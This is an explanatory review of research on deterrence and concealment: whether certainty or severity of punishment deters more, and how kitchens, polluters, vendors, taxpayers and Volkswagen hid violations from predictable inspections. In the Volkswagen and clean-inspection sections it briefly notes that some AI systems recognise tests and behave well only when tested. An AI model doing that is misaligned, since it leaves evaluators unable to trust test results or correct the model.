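A study of an Italian clemency gives a much larger estimate of the effect of sentence length. Italy released prisoners early and suspended the rest of their sentences, which they would have to serve if they reoffended. According to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that re-examined the study, each 10 per cent increase in the suspended sentence went with 7.4 per cent fewer convictions. But among prisoners with the same original sentence, those with more time suspended had also spent less time in Italy's overcrowded prisons. If those prisons made people more likely to reoffend, the study may have measured that effect instead of deterrence. The study again measured convictions, which would also fall if people facing longer suspended sentences took more care not to be caught.

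### Why being caught might matter more

One possible reason that the chance of punishment deters more than its severity is that offenders care less about punishment further in the future. Suppose someone gives each year of a prison sentence 20 per cent less weight than the year before. A five-year sentence then feels like 3.4 years and a ten-year sentence like 4.5, so doubling the sentence makes the threat only a third worse, while doubling the chance of serving five years makes it twice as bad. Nagin warns that this does not show that all punishment should be swift. Anyone would prefer to pay a fine later, but a person may sensibly want to get a prison term over with.

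Another reason is that a caught offender often loses what he gained. Suppose a thief stands to gain $500 and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, losing the $500 and paying a $1,000 fine. On average he makes $200. Raising the fine by a tenth lowers that average by $20. Raising the chance of being caught by a tenth, to 22 per cent, lowers it by $30, because he also keeps the $500 less often.

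Detection can also damage a person's standing before any court has imposed a sentence. Nagin suggests that the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of a job may far exceed the formal punishment, and that an arrest alone may bring them about. Fluet and Mungan (2020), in *Reputational versus Beckerian Sanctions*, work out how this would make certainty the stronger deterrent. In their model, employers and neighbours cannot see who breaks a rule, only who has a conviction. A conviction proves that someone is an offender, but a clean record is weaker evidence of honesty because it may belong to an offender who escaped. The reputational loss from a conviction is

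R = D · F / [1 − p(1 − F)]

where p is the detection probability, F is the share of people who obey the rule, and D is the reputational loss an offender would suffer if everyone's conduct were visible.

Suppose half the population obeys the law and D is worth $1,000. At a detection probability of 10 per cent, a conviction costs an offender $526 in reputation. At 50 per cent it costs $667, because a larger share of the people with clean records have obeyed the law. The expected reputational loss rises from $53 to $333, more than sixfold, while the probability rises fivefold. A heavier fine raises neither the reputational loss from a conviction nor the expected reputational loss. If the fine is $1,000 and the detection probability is 10 per cent, their formula makes crime about 55 per cent more responsive to a small change in the probability than to the same proportional change in the fine.

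The advantage of certainty shrinks as the fine grows relative to the reputational loss. Fluet and Mungan propose testing the theory by comparing crimes that carry different amounts of stigma, but they do not run the test. If the theory is right, the advantage should be smallest for violations that nobody thinks shameful, such as minor parking offences.

Their model assumes that only the state controls the probability of detection. If violators can hide, the threat of a damaged reputation gives them a reason to do so, just as a fine does. In the worked example, a violator who faces a $200 fine spends $23 on concealment and has a 5 per cent chance of detection. If detection would also cost him $800 in lost reputation, he spends $39, as he would under a $1,000 fine, and his chance of detection falls to 1 per cent. Adding stigma would still deter more people in this example than the fine alone,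 but those who committed violations anyway would be harder to detect.

Laboratory results support the idea that certainty owes its advantage over severity to features of real life such as delay, stigma and mistaken beliefs about the odds of punishment. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2012) had experimental subjects decide whether to comply with a rule, and varied the chance and size of the penalty. Contrary to the usual field result, a more severe penalty deterred violations better than an equivalent increase in its probability. Laboratory penalties usually follow within minutes, don't put anyone's job at risk, and have known odds. Under these conditions, decisions may depend mostly on dislike of risk, and in Becker's model people who dislike risk respond more to severity than to certainty.

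### What people believe about detection

Potential violators can respond only to the risk of detection they perceive. A review by the research company NSI (2024) describes a large gap between actual and perceived risk in many cases, and concludes that behaviour mostly follows perceived risk. Surveys that Nagin cites are consistent with this, since people who think they are likely to be punished report less offending and less intention to offend. But the surveys don't show whether the perception or the behaviour comes first, because people who offended and got away with it may then have lowered their estimate of the risk.

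A new penalty may also go largely unnoticed. In the study of young American men and the adult courts, those who reached adulthood raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by only 5.2 percentage points on average. This may partly explain why their reported offending did not clearly change.

Mistaken beliefs can also help enforcers. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) reports Durlauf and Nagin's suggestion that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. If so, a small rise in the perceived probability of detection could have a large effect where people think detection is very unlikely. This might explain why a few more patrols, or an advertising campaign about enforcement, can change behaviour more than the actual odds of detection would justify.

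*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which the Danish tax authorities tested both actual detection and beliefs about detection on a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined a random half and deliberately left the other half alone. The next year, the authorities sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

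The audits measured evasion regardless of whom the inspectors suspected. Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties, such as employers and banks, also reported to the state, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the 2010 working-paper version, put the rates at 0.3 per cent and 37 per cent respectively, with third parties reporting 95 per cent of all income. On those figures, the remaining 5 per cent of income accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion.

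Most Danes may be honest about their wages because they have little choice. The tax office can compare the salary an employee declares with the one his employer reports, so he would need his employer's help to hide any of it. The 37 per cent figure may be too low, because even a thorough auditor can miss a plumber's cash payments.

People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the following year. Kleven and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the audit had changed taxpayers' beliefs about the chance of detection. Letters stating the probability of an audit had a similar effect, which was larger when that probability was higher. This is better evidence of compliance than a fall in arrests would be, because someone who declares more income owes more tax. But it does not rule out concealment, because a taxpayer who received a letter might have declared the income he thought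 an auditor would find and hidden the rest more carefully.

### When detection is almost certain

Hawaii's probation programme HOPE combined a high chance of detection with small penalties. A judge in Honolulu started it in 2004 for probationers, many of whom used drugs. They had to phone a hotline to learn whether they had a drug test that day, and a failed or missed test led quickly to a few days in jail. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports a randomised trial of HOPE with 493 probationers. After a year, 21 per cent of those in HOPE had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group failed 13 per cent of their drug tests, compared with 46 per cent in the other group.

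The programme also made drug use difficult to hide, because probationers had only hours to prepare for a test and missing one counted as a violation. The reductions in drug use are therefore hard to explain as better concealment, although a probationer might have switched to a drug the test did not cover.

The Honolulu results did not carry over to other places. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, which found no significant difference overall in new arrests between the programme and ordinary probation. The sites may have differed from Honolulu in the people they supervised or in how strict ordinary probation already was. Whatever the reason, the Honolulu trial alone is weak evidence that swift and certain sanctions reduce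 crime in general.

The fine-payment study in Nagin's review shows the same combination working in a simpler setting. A debtor who faces jail for not paying a fine cannot hide the violation, because the court knows who has paid. The researchers called the resulting rise in payments "the miracle of the cells". Nagin takes the name as a reminder that certainty alone is not enough, and that the consequence can be modest but has to be unpleasant enough to outweigh the gain from the violation.

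A fine may fail to deter even when detection is certain. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with children whose parents collected them late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals rose and settled at almost twice their earlier level. When the centres abolished the fine twelve weeks later, the number of late arrivals stayed high.

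These parents kept arriving late and paid the fine. They could not hide their lateness, because the teacher saw every late arrival. They may have felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may have learned from the fine how mild the consequences would be. Either way, the experiment tested a very small fine, and it does not show that a fine of several hundred shekels would have failed.

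### Where violators could have hidden

Most of this research does not measure concealment, and much of it concerns situations where concealment was difficult. A robber cannot easily hide a robbery from a police officer standing on the corner. The Danish employees could not change their employers' reports, and the Haifa parents could not collect their children without meeting the teacher. Experiments on concealment give people an obvious way to spend money or effort on lowering their chance of detection, but few of these studies did.

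The finding that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity may depend on how the authorities detect violations. The strongest results come from patrols, unannounced drug tests and reports by third parties, all of which also make violations harder to hide. Adding inspections that don't make hiding harder, such as more visits to the gate of a factory with a buried pipe, may produce a different response.

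## Studies that measured concealment directly

A few studies have tested for concealment by using a second measurement that violators either did not control or did not foresee. For instance, a researcher could secretly sample a river before and after a rise in fines to tell whether the factories along it had cut their discharges or only hidden them better.

| Setting | What the authorities checked | What researchers compared it with |
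|---|---|---|
| Hospital and nursing-home kitchens in Arizona | Food hygiene, by video call at an agreed time | Unannounced visits to the same kitchens |
| The air in American counties | Pollution every sixth day, on published dates | Satellite data for all days |
| Fish markets in Chile | Stalls, during a ban on selling hake | Purchases by people posing as shoppers |
| Firms in Ecuador | Reported revenue | The costs that the same firms reported |
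| Volkswagen's diesel cars | Exhaust in a laboratory | Exhaust on the road |
| A tax game played by students | Declared income | Income and hiding recorded by a computer |

### Inspections by appointment

Health inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, normally visit kitchens without warning. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, the county began inspecting hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call, which inspectors had to arrange with the manager in advance. Most other kitchens still got surprise visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compares 619 establishments that switched to video calls with 13,660 that did not.

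An inspector on a video call might miss a dirty floor, so a fall in recorded violations could mean that inspectors saw less. Makofske therefore began with five violations that inspectors check with a thermometer or a test strip in both kinds of inspection, such as food stored at the wrong temperature. Before some establishments switched to video inspections, inspectors found about one of these violations there in every four surprise visits. They found 53 per cent fewer by video, after adjusting for the results of surprise visits elsewhere at the time. When the surprise visits resumed, the number returned to its old level. Managers seem to have corrected the violations before the call and let them recur afterwards.

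The food was cold enough on the morning of the call, so the kitchen complied then. But chilling food properly only when an inspector is due mainly lowers the kitchen's chance of being caught for violations during the rest of the year, so it is a form of concealment.

Makofske tested two other explanations for the improvement. The first was that staff learned better hygiene by doing the tests themselves, as the county had hoped. The improvement should then have started after the first call and lasted, but almost all of it was already present at the first call, and none of it remained once surprise visits resumed. The second was that the pandemic made these kitchens more careful, but 116 surprise visits to them in the pandemic's first weeks, before the video calls began, found no such improvement.

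Managers also behaved as if they expected good results. They could choose before each inspection whether the county would publish a letter grade, and the share who agreed to publication rose from about 80 per cent to about 85 per cent for video inspections.

The count of all violations, including those hard to see on a screen, fell by 39 per cent in video inspections. The first surprise visit afterwards found 25 per cent more violations than before the switch (the abstract of Makofske's 2025 revision gives 41 and 28 per cent). Managers had apparently relaxed once they stopped expecting surprises. The increase was only 14.5 per cent when Makofske gave minor violations less weight, so many of the extra violations were minor. The increase came mostly from kitchens with poor records. Among higher-risk establishments, those with the worst inspections in 2018 had 46 per cent more violations by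 this weighted count, while those with perfect records that year showed no significant change.

The main weakness is that the second measurement is itself an inspection. An inspector returning to a kitchen after a long absence may have looked harder than usual, which would exaggerate the increase. The weighted count was back near its old level by the second surprise visit, possibly because managers expected surprises again or because they had fixed what the first visit found.

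Advance notice of inspections also changes what a fine can achieve. Suppose a kitchen would spend $1,000 a year to keep its food cold enough every day, or $20 to do so for one morning, and inspectors come three times a year. If they come unannounced, a $400 fine makes daily compliance worthwhile, because three fines would cost $1,200. If they make appointments, the kitchen can spend $60 preparing for the three visits and never pay a fine. Raising the fine to $4,000 would not make it keep food cold on other days, because it would still avoid every fine.

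Other violations take more effort to hide than warm food, and a firm with more to lose will make more use of advance notice of an inspection. This fits the model in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, where such notice can make a lower fine the better choice.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

The United States sets limits on particulate matter, the fine particles in outdoor air. Many of the monitors that check these limits run only every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the monitoring dates before the year begins. If a county exceeds the limits, its factories face stricter rules, and it may eventually lose federal highway money.

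Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that monitored the air every sixth day. Particulate pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. A six-day cycle does not line up with the working week or the weather, so it is hard to explain the gap by anything other than the monitoring. Zou found no gap around sites that monitored every day, or around monitors for pollutants that had no legal limit.

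The gap also disappeared when a monitor closed. Zou followed 490 closures and found that pollution rose on days that would have been monitored and barely changed on other days. Polluters had therefore been cutting emissions on monitored days without increasing them later to compensate, so monitoring made the air slightly cleaner, but only on one day in six.

Counties with many wood-product factories were especially likely to have large gaps between pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. These factories typically use only about 60 per cent of their capacity, so they may find it easy to move production from one day to another. Local governments seem to have helped too. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. The difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined, but it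 suggests that governments were involved, because factory owners don't decide when cities issue warnings.

The gap was larger in counties that were closer to a penalty. It exceeded 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and was almost zero when the air had recently been clean. This is the best field evidence in this group that the threat of a sanction drives concealment. But the counties differed in how likely they were to be penalised and not in how heavy the penalty would be.

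The satellite passes over once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures all the air above a square 10 kilometres wide. Zou therefore cannot tell which factories cut back, or what they did at night. The average gap also does not show how many counties met the limits only because their air was cleaner on monitored days.

More frequent monitoring might remove much of the problem. The gap was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant around sites that monitored every third day. However, Zou found signs that polluters could still exploit that schedule in some places.

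Local governments often run the air pollution monitors, and some may switch them off when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined whether more than 1,300 monitors tended to stop on days when the local government had forecast bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took samples 33 per cent less often on such days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with a similar pattern. The evidence is statistical, so it cannot prove that anyone switched off a particular monitor on purpose.

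### Vendors who learned from inspections

In Arizona the county told kitchens when it would inspect them, but violators can also work this out for themselves. A trial in Chile tracked fish vendors as they did so. Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, worked with the national fisheries authority, which sent inspectors to randomly chosen markets to fine vendors who broke the ban. The trial also randomized how often the inspectors came and how predictable their visits were. Meanwhile, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake.

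The inspections reduced illegal sales but did not end them. Many vendors took the hake off display and still sold it to shoppers who asked. Where inspectors kept to a regular schedule, vendors learned it and moved their sales to other days and markets, so the inspections became less effective over time. Frequent inspections also worked less well than infrequent ones.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this by what a vendor learns from each visit, for instance that inspectors rarely look in the coolers at the back of the stall. In their model, a vendor gains v from selling hake and pays a fine Ω if an inspector catches him. He believes that an inspector will come with probability θ. He can also hide the fish at a cost of c, and hiding protects him on a share g of visits. His average gain is

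v − θΩ if he sells openly

v − θΩ(1 − g) − c if he sells from hiding

The seller chooses the option with the larger payoff, or stops selling if both payoffs are negative. Suppose hake brings him $50 a day, the fine is $200 and hiding the fish costs $10.

| Chance of a visit | Share of visits on which hiding works | Gain from selling openly | Gain from selling hidden fish | What the vendor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
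| 30% | 20% | −$10 | −$8 | Stops selling |
| 60% | 20% | −$70 | −$56 | Stops selling |
| 60% | 80% | −$70 | $16 | Sells hidden fish |

Doubling the number of visits makes selling much less attractive at first. But the vendor also learns more quickly how to hide his sales, and once hiding works on four visits out of five, he starts selling again. Frequent inspections backfire only if what vendors learn from them outweighs the added risk of being caught, as apparently happened in the Chilean markets.

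The shoppers were a better source than the inspectors' logbooks, but they probably missed some sales. A cautious vendor might refuse to sell hake to a stranger but still sell it to his regular customers. If vendors became more cautious where inspectors came often, the shoppers would have recorded some of that caution as compliance.

The trial also included a campaign that told consumers about the ban and the damage done by overfishing. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak reported in a 2019 version of their paper that the campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the most effective inspection scheme. Vendors cannot make up for lost demand by hiding fish from inspectors. The Chilean government later expanded the campaign.

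Other enforcement schemes have lost their effect as people adapted. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a programme for punishing nurses who neglected their duties. It worked at first but had no effect after 18 months because health officials had undermined it.

More inspections can also fail to improve compliance without any sign that firms have become better at hiding violations. Makofske describes an experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2018) that doubled the frequency of environmental inspections at factories in India. The factories noticed the extra scrutiny, and inspectors cited them for more violations, but their average emissions did not change.

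### Moving the lie to another line

A firm can evade tax on its profit by underreporting revenue or overreporting costs. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied how firms in Ecuador responded when the tax authority obtained better information about their revenue. According to Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's summary, the firms raised their reported revenue to match but also raised their reported costs, so their total tax payments stayed the same.

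For example, a firm might report revenue of $100,000 and costs of $90,000, and pay tax on a profit of $10,000. If the tax authority shows that its revenue was $150,000, the firm can correct that figure and raise its reported costs to $140,000. An official who looked only at revenue would think the firm had stopped hiding $50,000, although it still pays tax on $10,000.

The lack of an independent measure of costs weakens this comparison. Some of the added costs may have been genuine, because a firm that omits sales from its accounts may also omit what it spent on them. But it is unlikely that these omitted costs would be just large enough to leave the tax bill unchanged.

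This also helps explain why reports from employers worked so well against evasion in Denmark. An employee whose employer reports his wages can invent far fewer costs to offset them than a firm can to offset its revenue.

### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that hid their true emissions from regulators. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car followed a standard sequence of speeds. The software recognised this test and switched the emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving the controls did much less, and the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Some AI systems can also recognise tests, which creates a similar problem for their evaluators.

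Thompson and colleagues (2014) exposed the gap by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. Zou cites their tests as a rare case in which researchers measured pollution themselves and compared it with the official results. He also likens the cars to the American counties, because in both cases emissions dropped below their normal level only while someone was measuring them.

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Those penalties do not show how the threat of punishment had affected the company beforehand. A larger threatened fine might have led it to build cleaner engines or to disguise the software better. The scheme's costs resembled those of the factory with the buried pipe, since the company could write the software once and use it in every car. The case came to light because the concealment failed, so it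 is of little help in estimating how many manufacturers have successfully hidden similar violations.

### Paying to hide in the laboratory

None of these field studies varied the size of the penalty, but Bayer and Sutter (2004) did in *The excess burden of tax evasion*, an experiment with 240 students at the University of Innsbruck. Each taxpayer played 20 rounds against the same student, who acted as the tax authority. In each round the taxpayer had an 80 per cent chance of earning 1,000 Taler, the currency of the experiment, and otherwise earned nothing. A taxpayer with an income could declare it and pay tax, or declare nothing and buy up to 10 units of concealment at 20 Taler each.

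The authority saw only the declaration. If it suspected a lie, it could buy up to 10 units of detection at 40 Taler each. With A units of detection and E units of concealment, the chance of proving the evasion was

A / (A + E)

If the authority bought three units and the taxpayer six, for example, the chance of detection was one in three. Neither side recovered what it spent on this contest, and Bayer and Sutter wanted to measure that waste. They set the tax at 25 or 40 per cent. A taxpayer who was caught paid the evaded tax plus a fine of 25 or 100 per cent of that amount.

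| Tax rate | Surcharge | Total an evader paid if caught | Predicted units of concealment | Actual units of concealment | Share of taxpayers with income who evaded | Predicted waste, share of income | Actual waste, share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 312.5 Taler | 3 | 6.9 | 54% | 11% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 100% | 500 Taler | 5 | 7.2 | 49% | 20% | 13.9% |
| 40% | 25% | 500 Taler | 5 | 8.0 | 68% | 20% | 20.1% |
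| 40% | 100% | 800 Taler | 8 | 8.0 | 63% | 31% | 17.0% |

The predictions assume risk-neutral taxpayers, who would have evaded in every round, and imply that a higher tax and a heavier fine should each increase waste. The higher tax increased waste, evasion and concealment, but the heavier fine had no statistically significant effect on any of them. Bayer and Sutter reached the same conclusion about waste in the published 2009 version, and advised policymakers worried about it to look at tax rates rather than penalties.

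In both middle rows, an evader who was caught paid 500 Taler, so the model predicts the same amount of hiding. Yet students hid more and evaded much more often when the tax was 40 per cent. Those who reported honestly paid 400 Taler in that group and 250 in the other. The students seem to have given more weight to what they would lose by telling the truth than to what they would lose if caught.

The fine may have had so little effect on waste partly because a drop in the number of evaders offset any extra hiding by the rest. Fewer evaders also give the authority less reason to investigate, which makes hiding less necessary. Under the heavier fine, average concealment per evader was slightly higher and evasion was slightly lower, consistent with this explanation, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

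The participants may also have had little room to hide more. Under the lighter fine and lower tax, they bought almost seven units, though the model predicted three. At the higher tax rate, they already bought the maximum of 10 units in about half of evasions, so in those cases they could not have hidden more when the fine went up, even if they wanted to.

Bayer and Sutter suggest that the students' behavior reflects a combination of loss aversion and moral restraint. People who see the tax as a loss from money they already have may spend heavily to avoid it, which would explain all the hiding. Scruples would explain why the same people often paid the tax. Dislike of risk cannot fully explain why so many students told the truth, because someone who dislikes risk would evade only if evasion earned more on average than honesty, and the taxpayers ended up with less than they would have earned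 by always declaring their income.

The best evidence for moral scruples comes from the 2.5 per cent of taxpayers who declared their income every time, even though the authorities they faced often stopped checking them and a single lie would have been very profitable. Scruples could also weaken the effect of the fine, because a heavier penalty does not change the behaviour of someone who would not cheat anyway. Bayer and Sutter offer these explanations tentatively, since they did not design the experiment to test them.

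Being caught did more to increase concealment than to reduce evasion. The authorities proved 390 of 1,121 evasions. Depending on the tax and the fine, 33 to 53 per cent of the taxpayers who were caught declared their next income, close to the average for all taxpayers. Among those who evaded again, about 70 per cent bought more concealment than before. The authorities seem to have expected the opposite, since they usually spent less on detection the next time the same taxpayer declared nothing.

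This comparison probably understates how much being caught improved honesty. Frequent evaders are caught more often, so even an average rate of honesty afterwards may have been an improvement for them. The result could still explain why earlier laboratory experiments usually found that an audit makes people much more honest, while studies of real tax returns found hardly any effect. Bayer and Sutter point out that participants in those experiments had no way to hide, so they could avoid being caught again only by telling the truth.

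When taxes were high, the heavier fine still raised the tax authority's net revenue over the 20 rounds from 918 to 2,481 Taler per pair, partly because the authority spent less on detection. At the low tax rate, the heavier fine made little difference to net revenue.

The experiment is a limited test of heavy penalties because the heavier surcharge raised the total that a caught evader paid by only 60 per cent, and the participants were students playing for an average of about 12 euros. With 30 pairs in each version of the game, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of the fine.

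### How large concealment was beside compliance

In most of these settings, violations were easy to hide and the violators knew when or how the authorities would look. Kitchen staff can chill food in a morning, and a vendor can put fish in a cooler. There was less concealment where it required many people to act together, as in the American counties, and it increased there when a penalty was close.

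The Arizona study comes closest to measuring concealment and deterrence in the same places. Advance notice removed about half of the tested violations from the record. If the surprise visits before and after the video calls were equally thorough, violations rose by about 25% without the threat of surprise, so the threat had been preventing roughly one violation in five. The two figures can't be subtracted from each other because they cover different sets of violations, but they show that the same kitchens obeyed the rules because of inspections and also evaded inspections when they could.

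Researchers have had far more opportunities to study foreseeable detection than heavier sanctions. A pandemic or a published calendar can make inspections predictable for some violators but not others. A government can rarely fine two taxpayers different amounts for the same offence, because the law has to treat them equally. Bayer and Sutter give this as one reason for working in a laboratory. Evaders are also unlikely to tell anyone what they spend on hiding. The claim that heavier fines lead to more hiding therefore still rests mostly on theory, and the one direct test among these studies found no clear sign of it.

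## Whether those most careful to avoid detection are the most compliant

A factory owner can avoid sanctions by treating all the factory's waste or by hiding the pipe that discharges it. Treating the waste leaves the owner with little to fear from inspectors, but a well-hidden pipe may protect the owner almost as well. Inspectors choosing which factories to visit need to know which approach is more common and what outward signs distinguish the two.

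### Fear as a reason to comply

People who fear a sanction most have the most reason to comply, because compliance is the surest way not to be caught. Sanchirico describes people who refrain from wrongdoing as having, in effect, chosen forbearance as their main way of avoiding detection. In the simple model, violating is also less attractive to someone who would lose more from being caught, however well he hides. A pharmacist who would lose her licence as well as pay a fine should therefore break fewer rules than an unlicensed seller who would only pay the fine.

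Some firms go further and give up things that the rules allow. *Sanctions Overcompliance* (Verdier, 2023) examines this behaviour in firms subject to American economic sanctions. Here "sanctions" means the rules themselves, which forbid certain dealings with listed foreign people and companies, and the authorities fine firms that break them. Verdier defines overcompliance as refraining from an otherwise desirable transaction that the law allows. For example, an American bank may end all its business with a Russian bank when the rules forbid only certain kinds of account. It may also drop an unlisted Russian bank because one of that bank's shareholders is listed. A European bank may follow American rules that do not bind it.

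Verdier explains much of this as a reasonable response to uncertainty. In one of his examples, an American manufacturer owns part of a joint venture in Russia. The venture is a Russian company and may sell to listed customers, but its American chief executive may not take part in those sales. She could leave the sales to her colleagues, but American officials might not believe that she had stayed out of them. Several American companies in this position left Russia.

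Enforcement can make such caution seem reasonable. The US Department of Commerce fined Federal Express for delivering packages that contained restricted goods, although the company objected that it carried millions of packages a day and did not know what was in them. An appeals court agreed with the department that the company was liable whether or not it knew. Verdier thinks that leaving a market may sometimes be the only practical way to control such a risk, even if thousands of lawful packages then go undelivered.

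Some firms are both very worried about detection and very compliant. But Verdier does not measure how often overcautious firms break the rules, and fear of a fine is only one of the motives he describes. Checking every transaction is expensive, and firms also worry about their reputations. By one count, more than 1,200 companies left Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and in many cases no rule required them to.

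Many foreign banks have also responded to the same rules by hiding information, removing the names of listed countries or parties from payment messages before sending them to American banks. They said they had already checked the payments and only wanted to stop the American banks' filters from delaying them needlessly. The authorities did not accept this, and many of the banks paid large fines. Some banks became overcompliant only after an investigation. In 2012, for example, HSBC settled a money laundering and sanctions evasion case by promising to check customers against the American lists in every country and currency, including at affiliates that American rules did not directly bind.

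### Skill at hiding

Only violators gain much from hiding a violation. Those who hide it well face a lower expected sanction, so the threat of sanctions deters them less.

The earlier worked example assumed that everyone was equally good at hiding. Suppose instead that half the population is skilled at it and half is unskilled. Each dollar spent on concealment is twice as effective for a skilled hider as it was in that example, and half as effective for an unskilled one. Everything else stays the same.

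| Hider | Fine | Spent on concealment | Detection probability | Share who violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | $100 | $11.5 | 5% | 83.5% |
| Skilled | $200 | $15.0 | 2.5% | 80.0% |
| Unskilled | $100 | $18.3 | 20% | 61.7% |
| Unskilled | $200 | $32.2 | 10% | 47.8% |

Skilled hiders violate more and get caught less under either fine. Doubling the fine gets about 14 in every 100 unskilled people to comply, but only 3 or 4 in every 100 skilled ones, so the remaining violators are, on average, better at hiding.

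Unskilled violators spend about twice as much on concealment per violation as skilled ones, and they are also more compliant as a group. The more careful group is therefore the more compliant one if care is measured by money or effort, but the less compliant one if it is measured by how well people escape detection. The first pattern does not hold for people who cannot hide at all, because under the $200 fine they spend nothing and all comply.

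Bebchuk and Kaplow's *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* (1993) considers the best size for a fine when some people are harder to catch than others. Becker's case for the largest possible fine still holds if the authority knows how hard each person is to catch before it spends anything on investigating them, because it can then choose a suitable level of enforcement for each group and combine it with the maximum fine. If the authority learns this only after catching someone, or never learns it, the best fine may be below the maximum.

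An invented example shows one way this can happen. Each illegal discharge does $1,000 of harm. With few inspectors, the authority catches 10 per cent of discharges from exposed factories and 1 per cent from secluded ones. The maximum fine of $10,000 then gives an expected fine of $1,000 for exposed factories but only $100 for secluded ones. With more inspectors, the detection rates rise to 25 and 15 per cent. If the fine stays at $10,000, the expected fines become $2,500 and $1,500, both more than the harm. Cutting the fine to $4,000 brings the expected fine for exposed factories back to $1,000, equal to the harm, while secluded factories face $600, six times the original amount.

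Hiring more inspectors is worthwhile only if the extra deterrence is worth more than their pay. Cutting the fine makes sense only if it also counts as a loss when a factory gives up a discharge that would have earned it more than $1,000. A legislature that wants no discharges would hire the inspectors and keep the $10,000 fine.

*Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment*, a more general treatment of penalties that affect people unequally, also finds that raising the probability of detection can be better than imposing large fines. A penalty that is right on average may deter some people too much and others too little.

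Field studies of concealment give some support to the view that fear of a sanction also leads people to hide violations. The American counties that timed their pollution most closely around the monitors were those with the most to fear from a penalty. By contrast, the Arizona kitchens with perfect records barely changed when surprise visits stopped, so the most compliant managers do not seem to have been the most attentive to inspections.

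### Secrecy among the innocent

Compliant firms also risk being fined if inspectors and courts make mistakes. Suppose a compliant firm has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly receiving a $100,000 fine, and a violator has a 40 per cent chance of rightly receiving it. If deleting old e-mails halved both risks, it would save the compliant firm $1,000 on average and the violator $20,000. The violator is much more likely to think deletion worth its cost, which fits Sanchirico's view that the innocent guard against liability on a smaller scale.

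But compliant firms may outnumber violators, so they can still account for a large share of secretive firms. They may also be secretive for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as protecting trade secrets or customers' privacy.

A firm may even hide that it is complying. A European Union law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. Verdier cites the argument that some of these companies, afraid of American fines, leave Cuba or Iran entirely and hide their compliance from European authorities by giving another reason, such as the risk of money laundering. Such a company's evasiveness alone does not show which law it is breaking, or whether it is breaking any.

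### What a clean inspection is worth

How much secrecy should raise suspicion depends on how common it is among violators and among compliant firms. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 firms violate a rule. Sixty per cent of the violators and 20 per cent of the compliant firms use secretive practices, such as keeping discussions off paper. An inspection catches 10 per cent of secretive violators and 50 per cent of open ones, and never accuses a compliant firm.

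| | Violators | Compliant firms | Chance that a firm is a violator | Violators caught | Chance after a clean inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive firms | 180 | 140 | 56% | 18 | 54% |
| Open firms | 120 | 560 | 18% | 60 | 10% |

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule, which here only requires dividing the violators in a group by all the firms in it. Before an inspection, a secretive firm is a violator with probability

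180 / (180 + 140) = 56%

An inspection removes 18 of the 180 violators from the group that still looks clean, which leaves

162 / (162 + 140) = 54%

If a firm is secretive, the probability that it has committed a violation rises from 30 to 56 per cent. An inspector should take that seriously, but it is far from proof, since 140 of the 320 secretive firms have done nothing wrong. If compliant firms were as secretive as violators, the probability would stay at 30 per cent.

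A clean inspection nearly halves the probability that an open firm is violating the rules, but hardly changes it for a secretive firm. The same problem arises with AI systems that behave well when they notice they are being tested. If better inspections caught half of the secretive violators too, a clean result would lower the probability for a secretive firm to 39 per cent.

An agency that judges its inspectors by the number of violations they find may send them to the wrong firms. In this example, a secretive firm is three times as likely as an open one to be a violator, but 100 visits to secretive firms uncover about 6 violations, while 100 visits to open firms uncover about 9. Inspectors who want good figures would learn to avoid secretive firms.

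### Why caught offenders mislead

Inspectors in the example catch 78 violators, and 60 of them (77 per cent) are open, although 60 per cent of all violators are secretive. A researcher who studied only the caught firms would conclude that violators seldom hide, because the inspections missed most of those that do.

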